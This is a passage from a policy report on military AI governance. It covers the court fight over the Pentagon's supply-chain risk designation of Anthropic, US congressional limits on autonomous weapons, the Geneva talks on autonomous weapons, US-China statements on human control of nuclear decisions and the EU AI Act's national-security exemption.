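On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which was based on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the judges asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable and read unclear wording in the government's favour because national security was at stake. The government had shown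 that Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms. The judges accepted that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during a mission.

The main legal question was whether the act applies only to suppliers that intend harm. The act covers the risk that someone may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product. Anthropic argued that "manipulate" implies malice because the words around it describe hostile acts, and the dissenting judge agreed that the act requires malice. The majority held that the ability to alter the model was enough, even though the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version once it was in use. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law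 firm note, warns that this reasoning could apply to almost any contractor, such as one that refuses to send its staff into a war zone without protection.

The two courts also disagreed about Hegseth's motive. The D.C. Circuit found that he had acted because contract talks failed, and saw no causal link to the company's public statements.

Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). A week later, 17 former national security officials backed the request, including former director of national intelligence Avril Haines and former national security advisers Susan Rice and Jake Sullivan. They called the process a sham because Hegseth announced the result four days before he formally decided it. They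 also argued that no company could keep a promise to build AI safely if "any safeguard DOD dislikes" could lead to a designation (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The group had served under presidents of both parties, but its best-known members were civilians from Democratic administrations.

Foretek (2026), in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*, reported that a think tank aligned with Trump filed a brief for the Pentagon in November, citing Anthropic's own statements about the dangers of frontier AI. On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing. As of 20 November, the full court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects it to do so because it has reversed rulings that favoured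 the government in three major cases since 2018.

Dissenting experts have less power in a court that defers to the government on national security than in the Senate, where doubt helped to defeat the nuclear test ban treaty in 1999. Judges in such a court resolve doubt in the government's favour, so former officials have to show that the serving secretary was unreasonable, which is much harder than showing that he may be wrong.

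Anthropic says the exclusion cost it billions of dollars in business. But it raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. A company with many other customers can afford to refuse the Pentagon, but a smaller firm that depends on defence contracts probably can't.

### What the other companies accepted

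The Pentagon replaced Anthropic, which had been reluctant, with several willing suppliers. By 1 May, eight companies had agreed to provide AI on its classified networks for "lawful operational use": SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. OpenAI and Google say they share Anthropic's two concerns, but they settled for weaker protection.

| Company | Position on surveillance and autonomous weapons | Who controls the safety settings |
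|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Refused both uses and lost its contract | The company wanted to keep its limits |
| OpenAI | Says neither use is acceptable | OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" |
| Google | The contract says its AI should not serve domestic mass surveillance, or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight | Google adjusts them at the government's request |

Google's contract reportedly allows "any lawful government purpose" and gives the company no veto over lawful operations. Alex Turner, a scientist at Google's own AI laboratory, called the contract's limits "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". OpenAI's terms look stronger as the company describes them, but the public has not seen the contract. Fudan University's review notes that no single company's usage policy can constrain the military much, because the military has eight suppliers and can switch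 to another model.

### Should a supplier be able to say no?

Michael argued that Anthropic was trying to make law. He told DefenseScoop that Congress writes bills, the president signs them, agencies issue regulations and the Pentagon obeys the result. He called it "not democratic" for one company to add rules "above and beyond what Congress has passed". He also said that if China launched a hypersonic missile and the United States had 90 seconds to shoot it down, a person might be too slow, and a private company should not decide how the forces could respond.

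Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed that the department "makes military decisions" and that a company should not intervene in particular operations. But he thought a company could set broad limits in advance on what it sells. The government would then know before signing a contract which jobs needed another tool.

The Pentagon's argument is strongest once an operation has begun, because it is dangerous for a commander who has planned around a piece of software to learn midway that its maker objects. The argument is weaker as a claim about democracy, because Congress has passed no general law on autonomous weapons. The detailed rules that Michael wanted companies to rely on are largely the department's own, and its leaders can change them. Congress has passed laws on surveillance, but critics can reasonably ask whether laws written before these models existed cover what the models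 can do.

The missile example gives the Pentagon's position only limited support. Directive 3000.09 already makes an exception for supervised defence against sudden attack, so a contract could have done the same without allowing every other autonomous weapon. The Pentagon could also have ended the contract and bought from a rival, as it later did, without designating Anthropic a security risk. Amodei's position has a drawback too, because if every major supplier adopted the same limits, a few executives would have decided a question of national defence that voters never asked them to decide.

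### Differences inside the forces

Serving officers have been more cautious than Hegseth, though none of those involved in the public dispute has openly opposed him. Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads US Special Operations Command, told a conference in Tampa in May 2026 that troops "have to be very careful" about how they use AI in killing. He said he could imagine AI choosing targets one day, but people would first need to be confident it would "deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered".

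When AP asked about these remarks, a Pentagon official who would not be named said the department had a different priority and wanted "functional battlefield tools" that help troops find targets sooner and strike them faster. Bradley's own staff talked mostly about saving time. His senior enlisted adviser, Sergeant Major Andrew Krogman, expected AI to take over administrative work, and his head of acquisition, Melissa Johnson, said it should support operators' judgment without replacing it. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who commands the air force's special operations, told Congress that his troops used AI in the Iran war to produce lower-classification versions of top-secret intelligence within seconds, which they could then share with drone operators.

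Toner thinks both accounts are true, because the military uses AI both in offices and in targeting. Her centre studied an army corps that used AI to direct artillery as efficiently as the best American unit of recent times, with 2,000 fewer people. A commander who gets that result has a strong reason to keep the system, even if he worries about its mistakes.

Bradley's warning is useful evidence because it was not what his superior wanted to hear. But he asked for care in using the technology and did not endorse a law, so neither side in Congress can fairly cite him as a supporter. His remarks and those of a few colleagues don't show what most officers think. Younger officers who operate these weapons, or who would face the enemy without them, may see the risks differently.

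### From the Pentagon's directive to a bill

The Anthropic dispute gave Congress a reason to act. In March, Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced the AI Guardrails Act, which would require human authorisation before an autonomous weapon kills and ban the use of AI to spy on Americans or launch nuclear weapons, according to CBS News' *Slotkin proposes legislation to limit Defense Department's use of AI*. An amendment by Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, would have barred agencies from retaliating against technology firms that limit how customers use their products, but it failed that month along party lines, Newsmax's *Sen. Slotkin Introduces Bill Limiting Pentagon AI Use* (2026) reported.

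More Democratic bills followed, including one that Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona, a former navy pilot, wrote with Representative Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia. Kelly then added a provision to the annual defence authorisation bill to keep people in charge of lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*).

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its version of the 2027 defence bill on 10 June. Its Republican majority accepted AI rules mostly from a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, along with substantial parts of the Kelly-Subramanyam bill. The rules repeat the directive's phrase about "appropriate levels of human judgment" but specify its requirements in more detail. Operators must be able to supervise an autonomous weapon, stop it and take manual control. The weapon must record which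 targets it selected and why, and the department must collect data on failures and near misses. AI may never decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

The text's most important effect would probably be to make the directive's review a legal requirement, which the Barrier Removal Board could not waive. The Pentagon would give up some freedom, but the law would follow a standard the department had written for itself. The committee also urged the department to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI. An agency that writes the first rule on a subject can influence the law even when it does not want legislation, because legislators start from wording that officials already know how to apply.

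The committee left out some of the stricter proposals, including Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's ban on using AI to choose targets for nuclear weapons. Its protections against domestic surveillance are also less specific than those in other Democrats' bills. Of the two uses that Anthropic refused, the text therefore covers autonomous weapons much more fully than surveillance. Republicans on the committee would accept limits on the armed forces that came from the Pentagon's own policy, but House Republicans would not protect a company that set its own limits.

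Human approval may also mean little at the speed of current operations. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress in September that approval might not be enough to ensure control. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. Many officers can check targets at the same time, so each target may get much longer than that, but the officers are clearly under pressure to approve the list. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants a "five-second rule" to guarantee at least a few seconds of human thought before an AI weapon fires. This would prevent automatic clicking but would not give anyone enough time to check whether a building was a school.

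### A new command and an unfinished law

While Congress debated these limits, Hegseth ordered the department on 30 September to prepare an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027, under a four-star officer whom the Senate would have to confirm. The Senate committee's bill would create a similar command with its own budget line and dedicated careers, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Such a command would resemble the Chemical Warfare Service, which helped defeat the ban on poison gas in 1926, more closely than anything now in the Pentagon does. The new command's officers would owe their promotions to autonomous weapons, so they would have a personal reason to resist a treaty against them. But they would also know the weapons' faults better than anyone, and could give good safety advice if their leaders allowed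 it.

The bill that contains both the command and the limits has stalled. On 14 July the Senate voted 50–46 on a motion to take it up, short of the 60 votes required. The House passed its own version eight days later by 216 votes to 212, and staff from the two armed services committees began to negotiate a compromise, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reported that the chairman of the House committee was casting doubt on the new command in early December, when the AI rules were still not law.

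If Congress does not pass a final bill by 3 January 2027, both versions expire. Democrats won both houses in the November elections, and Reed, whose bill supplied most of the AI rules, is in line to chair the Senate committee. As chair, he could more easily put the rules into next year's bill, but Trump could still veto it.

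## International talks on military AI and what the major militaries accept

In 2023 the United States proposed international commitments on military AI based on the Pentagon's rules. The State Department presented its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February and published a final version in November. States that endorse it promise to have lawyers review new weapons, put senior officials in charge of the riskiest uses, test systems throughout their working life and be able to switch off any that malfunctions. No court or inspector can enforce these promises. American forces were already subject to similar rules under Directive 3000.09 and the ethical principles of 2020.

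The Pentagon supplied much of the declaration's content and also helped promote it. It joined the State Department in hosting the first meeting of endorsing states, in Maryland in March 2024. By the end of that year, nearly 60 states had endorsed the declaration, many of them American allies, but Russia and China had not.

In the February version, the State Department asked states to keep people in control of every action critical to informing and carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons, but the final version did not include this commitment. The United States, Britain and France had already made it publicly in 2022, so it would have required nothing new of the Pentagon.

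### Three summits and fewer signatures

The Netherlands and South Korea began a separate series of summits on responsible military AI in 2023. Each has ended with a non-binding text.

| Summit | States that endorsed the text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of the 85 taking part | No | No |

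China signed the first text, which was very general, but declined to sign the second, which was more specific and called for human control over the use of nuclear weapons. The United States signed both but declined to sign the third.

The American change is hard to attribute to the armed forces. The same version of Directive 3000.09 was in force throughout, and the ethical principles remained Pentagon policy. But the president and the defence secretary had changed, and the new secretary, Pete Hegseth, had published his strategy for faster adoption of AI a month before the A Coruña summit. Some officers may have welcomed the refusal, but it did not require a request from them.

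American votes at the United Nations changed in the same period. In 2023 the United States did not oppose a resolution that requested a report on autonomous weapons from the secretary-general, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. In 2025 it was one of only five states to vote against a resolution on military AI that mainly arranged informal discussions in Geneva, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The 2025 resolution required very little of any army, though the two resolutions differ, so the votes are not perfectly comparable.

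### A convention that one state can block

States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. This 1980 treaty restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or harm soldiers and civilians indiscriminately, and it includes a protocol on blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one government can block an agreement.

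The opponents have changed less than the supporters. In 2018 campaigners named Russia, the United States, South Korea, Israel and Australia as the main opponents of opening formal negotiations, according to Sky News Arabia's *واشنطن وموسكو تنتصران لـ"الروبوتات القاتلة*. In 2021 the convention's five-yearly review conference sent the subject back to a group of experts. Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* reported that Russia did not want to be bound in advance and that the American delegation preferred a non-binding text. By September 2026 South Korea and Australia were urging others to accept the experts' draft.

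The experts met formally for 30 days between 2024 and 2026. Their task was to agree on "elements of an instrument" without deciding whether the instrument would be a treaty. They finished in the early hours of 5 September 2026, after officially stopping the clock the evening before.

### What the experts agreed

The agreed text, none of which is binding, describes the weapons, confirms that the law of war applies to them, and calls for human control and judgment to make sure their use is lawful. It also lists ways to reduce risks and keep people accountable.

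The description of an autonomous weapon took years to settle. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the expert group, describes it as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention in those steps. According to the United Nations transcript of the last day, the Dutch chairman, Robert in den Bosch, explained that the final wording covers what a system is capable of, whatever its makers designed it for. A gun with a fully automatic mode would therefore fit the description even if its crew usually approved every shot.

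In den Bosch also explained how the description applies when officers choose a group of targets. A weapon seems to fall outside it if officers identify a particular column of tanks and send the weapon against that column, because they have chosen the targets themselves. The weapon falls within the description if they set it to attack any tanks it finds in a district, because it then selects the targets.

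This is a broad description for military powers to accept, but it committed them to little. The limits were harder to agree on. In den Bosch removed one paragraph because some delegations refused to accept "shall", which sounded like a treaty, while "should" might have weakened duties that states already had. He explained this to delegates when presenting a new draft two days before the end, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Austria regretted the removal because the paragraph had covered manufacturing, among other subjects.

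More went in the last hours. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists what the final text lost:

- references to the design and development of the weapons
- international law other than the law of war
- ethical considerations
- references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability

Human Rights Watch blames "certain states, including Russia and the United States", but does not say which state wanted which cut. The first cut is probably the most useful to a defence ministry, because a limit on design affects every laboratory and contract for years before a limit on use would affect a commander on the day of an attack.

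Turkey, which makes and exports armed drones, joined the consensus on the understanding that the report created no new legal duties and did not require constant, direct human control of a weapon at every stage. Its delegate added that nobody should read the report as requiring states to share source code or training data, and that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding treaty. Many other supporters of the report wanted it to lead to such a treaty.

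### The objections

The American delegation presented its objections as legal ones. It wanted the text to separate what the law already requires from what would be new, and it pointed out that the states taking part belong to different treaties. According to a transcript from the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, held the following week, the delegation asked for a multi-year mandate, more meetings each year, and subgroups for legal and technical problems. It also proposed that states voluntarily tell one another how they apply the law of war to these weapons.

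Military lawyers who expect to apply a rule have good reason to want it exact. But requests for exact wording also delay a treaty, and it is difficult to tell from outside whether precision or delay is the stronger motive. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reported that the United States and Russia prefer national guidelines to binding international rules, and that Washington sought flexibility on how people exercise judgment. National guidelines would leave the Pentagon free to rewrite its directive.

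Russia objected more directly. Its delegate said at the same meeting that existing law fully covers weapons that use AI, that he saw no convincing argument for preventive restrictions, and that the weapons have big advantages and could reduce harm. He agreed that people should keep control but wanted each state to decide how, which would make it hard for one state to accuse another of lacking control.

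Russia also insists that the subject stay within the convention. It voted against the 2023 resolution, saying the text undermined the expert group in Geneva. The consensus rule gives Russia a veto there that it would not have in the General Assembly, but preferring the convention doesn't prove that Russia intends to block an agreement. South Africa, which wants a negotiating mandate, also warned against moving the talks elsewhere.

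Israel has opposed binding rules for years, usually arguing that existing law is sufficient and that more precise weapons could spare civilians. Khaama Press, summarising Reuters, listed Israel with the United States and Russia among the major military powers that opposed the treaty supporters' approach in November 2026.

India, which voted against the 2023 resolution, has been more careful. It praised the agreed elements but wanted more discussion rather than a quick treaty, and it asked others not to stigmatise the technology or hinder legitimate research. It also noted that states face different security conditions. Its armed forces would probably have made the same point, since India has two nuclear-armed neighbours.

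### The case for binding rules

Around 100 states wanted binding rules by November 2026. Many rely on the argument, explained by the Turkish news site Anews, that the person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. The law of war requires commanders to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military gain, which is hard to do when the time and place of the attack are unknown.

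In a working paper, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people and restricting the rest to targeting objects that are military by nature. Under this rule, an autonomous weapon could target a tank but not a house where soldiers are sleeping, because a house is not military by nature.

Austria was more concerned that each country would interpret the law in its own way, and New Zealand wanted a treaty because it would set common standards. The UN human rights office added that armed groups and criminals could increasingly obtain weapons that target people unless governments banned them. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three campaign groups asked for a treaty within a year, before the weapons became entrenched in military practice. The history of blinding lasers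 supports acting early, since the Pentagon gave up those weapons before any unit depended on them.

Singapore gave the best answer to this case, and did not defend the weapons. It said that many people consider a binding treaty the gold standard, but that a premature one without the states that build and use the weapons would hardly be effective. Supporters of a treaty can reply that the Mine Ban Treaty changed the behaviour of many countries without Russia, China or the United States. But five European members have since left it because a neighbour that never joined kept using mines. States near a well-armed rival would have the same worry about autonomous weapons.

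### The November compromise

The review conference began in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that it open negotiations on binding rules. HeadTopics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*, published before the talks had finished, reported that Russia objected to the presence of observers such as the European Union, and that delegates had to continue informally. It also reported that the United States preferred any negotiations to last five years and that France tried to combine binding and non-binding rules.

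Early on Saturday 21 November, states at UN talks agreed that experts are to spend 2027 and 2028 developing an instrument on how the law of war applies to autonomous weapons, and to recommend in 2028 whether it should be binding. The conference president, Julien Thöni, said in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* that some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", so the delegates chose "develop".

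Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but conceded that people could see the glass as half empty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Campaigners called it watered down. Both descriptions are fair. The states have now ordered a text, whereas in 2021 they agreed only to keep talking. But the opponents kept their veto over its content and legal force, and the mandate concentrates on existing law, as the United States had asked. If the report about five years is right, Washington also accepted a shorter timetable than it wanted.

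Support for a treaty grew quickly before the conference, but the same states could still stop it. In September 2025, 42 states told the expert group that they were ready to negotiate (Stop Killer Robots, 2025). The campaign's count had passed 70 by August 2026 (Stop Killer Robots, 2026), and during the November conference it counted more than 95 states in favour of a treaty. These figures measure slightly different things, but together they show that support rose.

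The supporters could turn to the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. In October 2026, 163 states in its disarmament committee backed a call to negotiate an instrument. Negotiating there would produce a text faster, but the armies the supporters most want to restrain would not take part.

### Who decides to use a nuclear weapon

The agreements between Washington and Beijing are much shorter than anything written in Geneva. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and agreed that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The White House published a statement about keeping "human control over the decision", and an official Chinese summary echoed it, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*.

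The Lima promise did not require the American military to give up anything it is known to have wanted, because the United States had declared the same policy two years earlier. China may have given up slightly more, since it had not joined that declaration and had declined the Seoul text in September. But the Lima wording is narrower than the 2022 declaration, because it covers the decision to use a weapon but not the actions that inform the decision, such as judging whether an attack is under way.

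The difference could matter as China's nuclear force changes. The Pentagon estimated in 2023 that China had 500 operational warheads and would probably have more than 1,000 by 2030, many of them at higher readiness. Commanders of a force on higher alert have less time to assess a warning and may want software to help. The Lima wording would allow a computer to warn Xi of incoming missiles and recommend a response, as long as he gave the order.

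A 2025 vote suggests that the Western nuclear powers also prefer narrow wording. By 118 votes to 9, the UN General Assembly passed a resolution demanding human control and oversight over nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. The United States, Britain and France voted against it, although they had publicly promised human control. They may have objected to its broader scope, to its reference to eliminating nuclear weapons, or to any outside demand about their arsenals. Russia, Israel and North Korea also voted against the resolution, but China did not.

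The Lima statement led to little visible follow-up. Official talks on nuclear arms between the two countries had already stalled, and the statement set up no inspections. Compliance would be almost impossible to verify, because inspectors would have to see how a launch order travels from the leader to the missile crew, which is among the most secret information a state has.

### Three versions of one understanding

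Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's account of the Trump-Xi meeting in Shenzhen two years later covers much more than nuclear weapons, but his statements differ in scope. In the CNBC interview of 20 November 2026, he said that people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". Later in the interview, he said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. There is no written text, so nobody can check which version the two leaders accepted.

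| Promise | What armed forces would have to change |
|---|---|
| People decide whether to use nuclear weapons | Nothing known |
| A person is involved in launching any major operation | Nothing known |
| AI is never autonomous in a major military action | Depends on whether a large drone attack counts as one |
| A person is involved in every military decision AI makes | A great deal, including automatic missile defences and drones that lose their radio link |

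No government is known to want software that starts wars by itself, so governments give up nothing by making the second promise in the table. The last promise would conflict with Directive 3000.09, which allows autonomous weapons. Both armies are also buying AI for speed, and this promise would take some of that speed away.

The Pentagon has not acted as if the strictest version of the agreement applied. It was still planning its Autonomous Warfare Command in early December. Bessent himself said the agreement had "nothing to do with competition" and that American laboratories had to stay ahead. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" but gave no details (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*).

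Bessent's part in the talks may explain the loose wording. He leads the administration's relations with China and had already discussed a channel for AI warnings with Vice Premier He Lifeng, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. A defence official would have had to ask what "involved" meant for a missile battery. Published accounts of the meeting do not mention a Pentagon role, though it may have had one.

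The leaders also discussed nuclear weapons in Shenzhen. With Vladimir Putin, they declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", according to Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026). Unlike the statement on AI, this one went into a written declaration. It repeats an old formula that every side had already approved, and officials had no such wording for AI.

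This understanding can be useful even though it is unwritten. Either government could cite it if the other's software caused an incident, and officials could use it as the basis for a written agreement. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the preparatory work for this is missing. He said that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless someone defines which decisions must stay with people, and that there are still few concrete scenarios of how an AI error might start or widen a war.

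### China, Russia and Israel

China and Russia hold no hearings like the American ones of 1963 and 1999, so outsiders have to guess what the generals advised. They base their guesses on diplomats' votes and speeches, some official writing and the weapons themselves.

| UN vote | United States | China | Russia | Israel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report on autonomous weapons, 2023 | Did not oppose | Abstained | Against | Abstained |
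| Human control of nuclear command systems, 2025 | Against | Did not oppose | Against | Against |
| Discussions on military AI, 2025 | Against | Did not oppose | Against | Against |

China's army belongs to the Communist Party, and Xi Jinping chairs the commission that commands it, so China's position at the Geneva talks is the party's. The army's own advice is unknown because its officers do not testify against government policy.

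In 2018 China said that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it did not propose to ban developing them. Its working paper that year defined these weapons so narrowly that the ban would have affected almost nothing. A weapon had to be lethal, act without human intervention during its whole task, have indiscriminate effects, and be able to learn and extend its abilities beyond what people expected. It also had to be impossible to stop once started, which few commanders want in a weapon, so the ban would not have covered a drone with an off switch.

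China joined the consensus on a much wider description in September 2026, when no prohibition depended on it. In a statement of only a few sentences the following week, it welcomed the report, supported developing rules within the convention and asked for a mandate that everyone could accept. China did not need to say more, because the United States and Russia were already resisting a treaty and being blamed for it.

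Chinese military writers expect AI to let commanders decide faster than an enemy, an advantage that Liao says the army has been seeking. That is hard to reconcile with another idea in their writing, which also appears in the army's official newspaper, that people must keep the final decision. The Chinese Communist Party insists on commanding the army, so it has reason to dislike weapons that act without orders. However, leaders who distrust their officers might prefer machines. Both points are inferences, and articles in an official newspaper show what the leadership is content to have officers read, not what they argue in private.

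There is less evidence of what the Russian military would accept. Russia's diplomats have consistently opposed new limits since at least 2021, and its armed forces have an immediate use in Ukraine for drones that can find targets under jamming. This suggests that the defence ministry agrees with the diplomats or instructs them. But since 2022 Russians have risked prosecution for "discrediting" the armed forces, so the absence of public disagreement is very weak evidence of what Russian officers think.

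Israel is more open, and some evidence comes from inside its forces. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 quoted unnamed intelligence officers who said they had sometimes spent about 20 seconds checking a person whom software had marked as a target in Gaza. The army replied that its analysts examine every target independently. The officers' accounts show that a promise of human involvement may require only a brief check. They were describing their work and took no position on a treaty, so their accounts leave open whether the army advised the government to oppose one.

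### Do militaries accept only what they already practise?

If armed forces agree only to rules they already follow, international talks on military AI can record existing practice but not change it. The idea is easiest to test on the United States, because its rules are public.

| Term | American practice | What happened internationally |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment over the use of force | Required by the directive, at "appropriate levels" | In the September 2026 text |
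| Traceable and reliable systems | Among the ethical principles of 2020 | Cut from the September 2026 text |
| Human decision to use nuclear weapons | Declared policy since 2022 | Agreed with China in 2024, though Washington opposed a wider UN demand in 2025 |
| No autonomous weapons that target people | No such rule | Proposed by the Red Cross, not agreed |

No term on military AI that the United States has accepted in international talks is known to have made its forces stop doing anything. To that extent, the record supports the idea that militaries accept only rules that match what they already do. The Political Declaration is also consistent with this idea, since the Pentagon had adopted its own rules first.

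But the United States did not always accept international terms that matched its existing practice. Traceability and reliability were already Pentagon principles when they were dropped from the Geneva text, and the United States was among the states pressing for changes, though it may not have asked for that one. It also refused the A Coruña text while its own directive remained in force. International rules are harder to accept because rivals and courts can cite them and changing them takes other governments' consent, whereas a department can waive or rewrite its own rule when a war or a new weapon makes it inconvenient.

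The idea is much harder to test on China or Russia, because outsiders don't know what their forces do in practice. Loose wording such as "human judgment" also makes it hard to refute, because the phrase can describe either a careful legal review or a click. The idea doesn't always hold, since the Pentagon accepted the protocol on blinding lasers under this same convention, although it had little use for the weapons by then.

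The talks of 2027 and 2028 could show more clearly whether militaries will give up weapons they expect to use, if the talks reach the Red Cross's proposal to ban autonomous weapons that target people. Armies at war already want drones that can find soldiers as well as vehicles when jamming cuts off the operator.

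## National-security exemptions in AI law

Armed forces and intelligence services have little reason to oppose an AI law that does not apply to them. A national-security exemption can therefore make a limit easier to pass, as the safeguards attached to the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty did, whereas an agency's veto stops a rule for everyone. But the military's lack of opposition to such a law does not show that it would accept the same limits on itself.

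### What the EU AI Act excludes

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 bans a few uses of AI and regulates others that it classes as high-risk, such as scoring loan applicants. It also sets duties for developers of general-purpose models. Article 2(3), reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, excludes AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion applies "regardless of the type of entity" involved, so it also covers a private contractor that runs software only for a spy agency. The article also does not affect member states' powers over national security.

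Recital 24, which guides how the Act is read but is not binding by itself, explains how the exclusion applies to systems with more than one purpose. If an army lends its image-analysis software to the police, the software comes under the Act, and the police must make sure it complies. A company that sells one product for both military and civilian purposes must make it comply from the start. But an intelligence service can buy that product and use it for national security without following the Act's rules for users. The word "exclusively" therefore restricts sellers much more than it does agencies.

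### How the exclusion grew

The European Commission's first draft, in April 2021, exempted only AI for exclusively military purposes. On 18 November 2022, the member states' ambassadors agreed a common position that widened the exemption to include defence and national security, as several states wanted, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations*. Ministers formally adopted the position on 6 December, according to Roccia's *A view from Brussels*.

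France pushed hardest for the exclusion of security and defence, according to minutes of the ambassadors' private meetings obtained for *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* (Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann, 2025). At the November meeting, its representative said that the exclusion "must be maintained at all costs". Italy, Hungary, Romania, Sweden, the Czech Republic, Lithuania, Finland and Bulgaria later supported the French position. The European Parliament resisted, and a participant on its side said the fight was "one of the toughest and we lost it".

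The nine governments had enough votes to block the Act if their demand was refused. Under the EU's voting rules, at least four states with more than 35 per cent of the population can block a law, and these nine have about 43 per cent. Nobody knows whether they would have voted down the whole Act over one clause, but Parliament's negotiators had to take the possibility seriously. The negotiators were also short of time, because Spain, which chaired the governments' side, wanted to finish before the 2024 European elections.

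The wording of the AI Act's national-security exemption came from an older dispute over phone and internet records. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that national-security activities fall outside EU law only when the state carries them out itself. A government that makes private companies store or hand over data is still subject to EU law. The legal scholar Plixavra Vogiatzoglou writes in *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Verfassungsblog, 2024) that governments responded in 2021 by proposing a broader exception for a privacy law, which also covered private companies. They later put almost the same words into the AI Act.

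It is less clear how much of this the security agencies asked for, because the minutes record what ambassadors said but not which ministry wrote their instructions. France also had commercial reasons for wanting looser rules. Its delegation warned in November 2023 that AI companies might move elsewhere. Many of the other changes France sought were for the police, such as a longer list of crimes for which they may use live facial recognition. Police who use these exceptions within the Act must still meet conditions such as getting authorisation, whereas an agency exempt under Article 2(3) has none to meet.

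### One model, four customers

Suppose a European company develops a general-purpose language model and sells it to a bank, a police force, an intelligence service and an army. The company must keep technical documentation on the model and give information to firms that build products on it. The annexes listed by EU-OSHA (2024), the EU's workplace safety agency, contain the details of these two duties. The company must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data. If the model is among the most powerful, the company must test it for serious risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. All these duties still apply when the company sells the model to the army and the intelligence service, because it also sells the model to civilians.

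The customers' duties depend on what they do with the model.

| Customer and use | Main duties under the AI Act | Other law |
|---|---|---|
| Bank scoring loan applicants | Assess the effect on people's rights, have trained staff supervise the system, keep records, tell applicants | Banking and data protection law |
| Police force weighing the reliability of evidence | Similar duties, with less public disclosure | Criminal procedure and data protection rules for police |
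| Intelligence service searching intercepted messages | None | National intelligence law, human rights law and sometimes EU data protection law |
| Army choosing targets | None | The law of war and the army's own rules |

A bank that builds its own credit-scoring tool from the general model also takes on the duties of a high-risk system's maker, such as managing risks and testing the tool before use. For now the four customers differ less than the table suggests, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, passed in July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk uses like these to December 2027. The Act's outright bans have applied to the bank and the police since February 2025.

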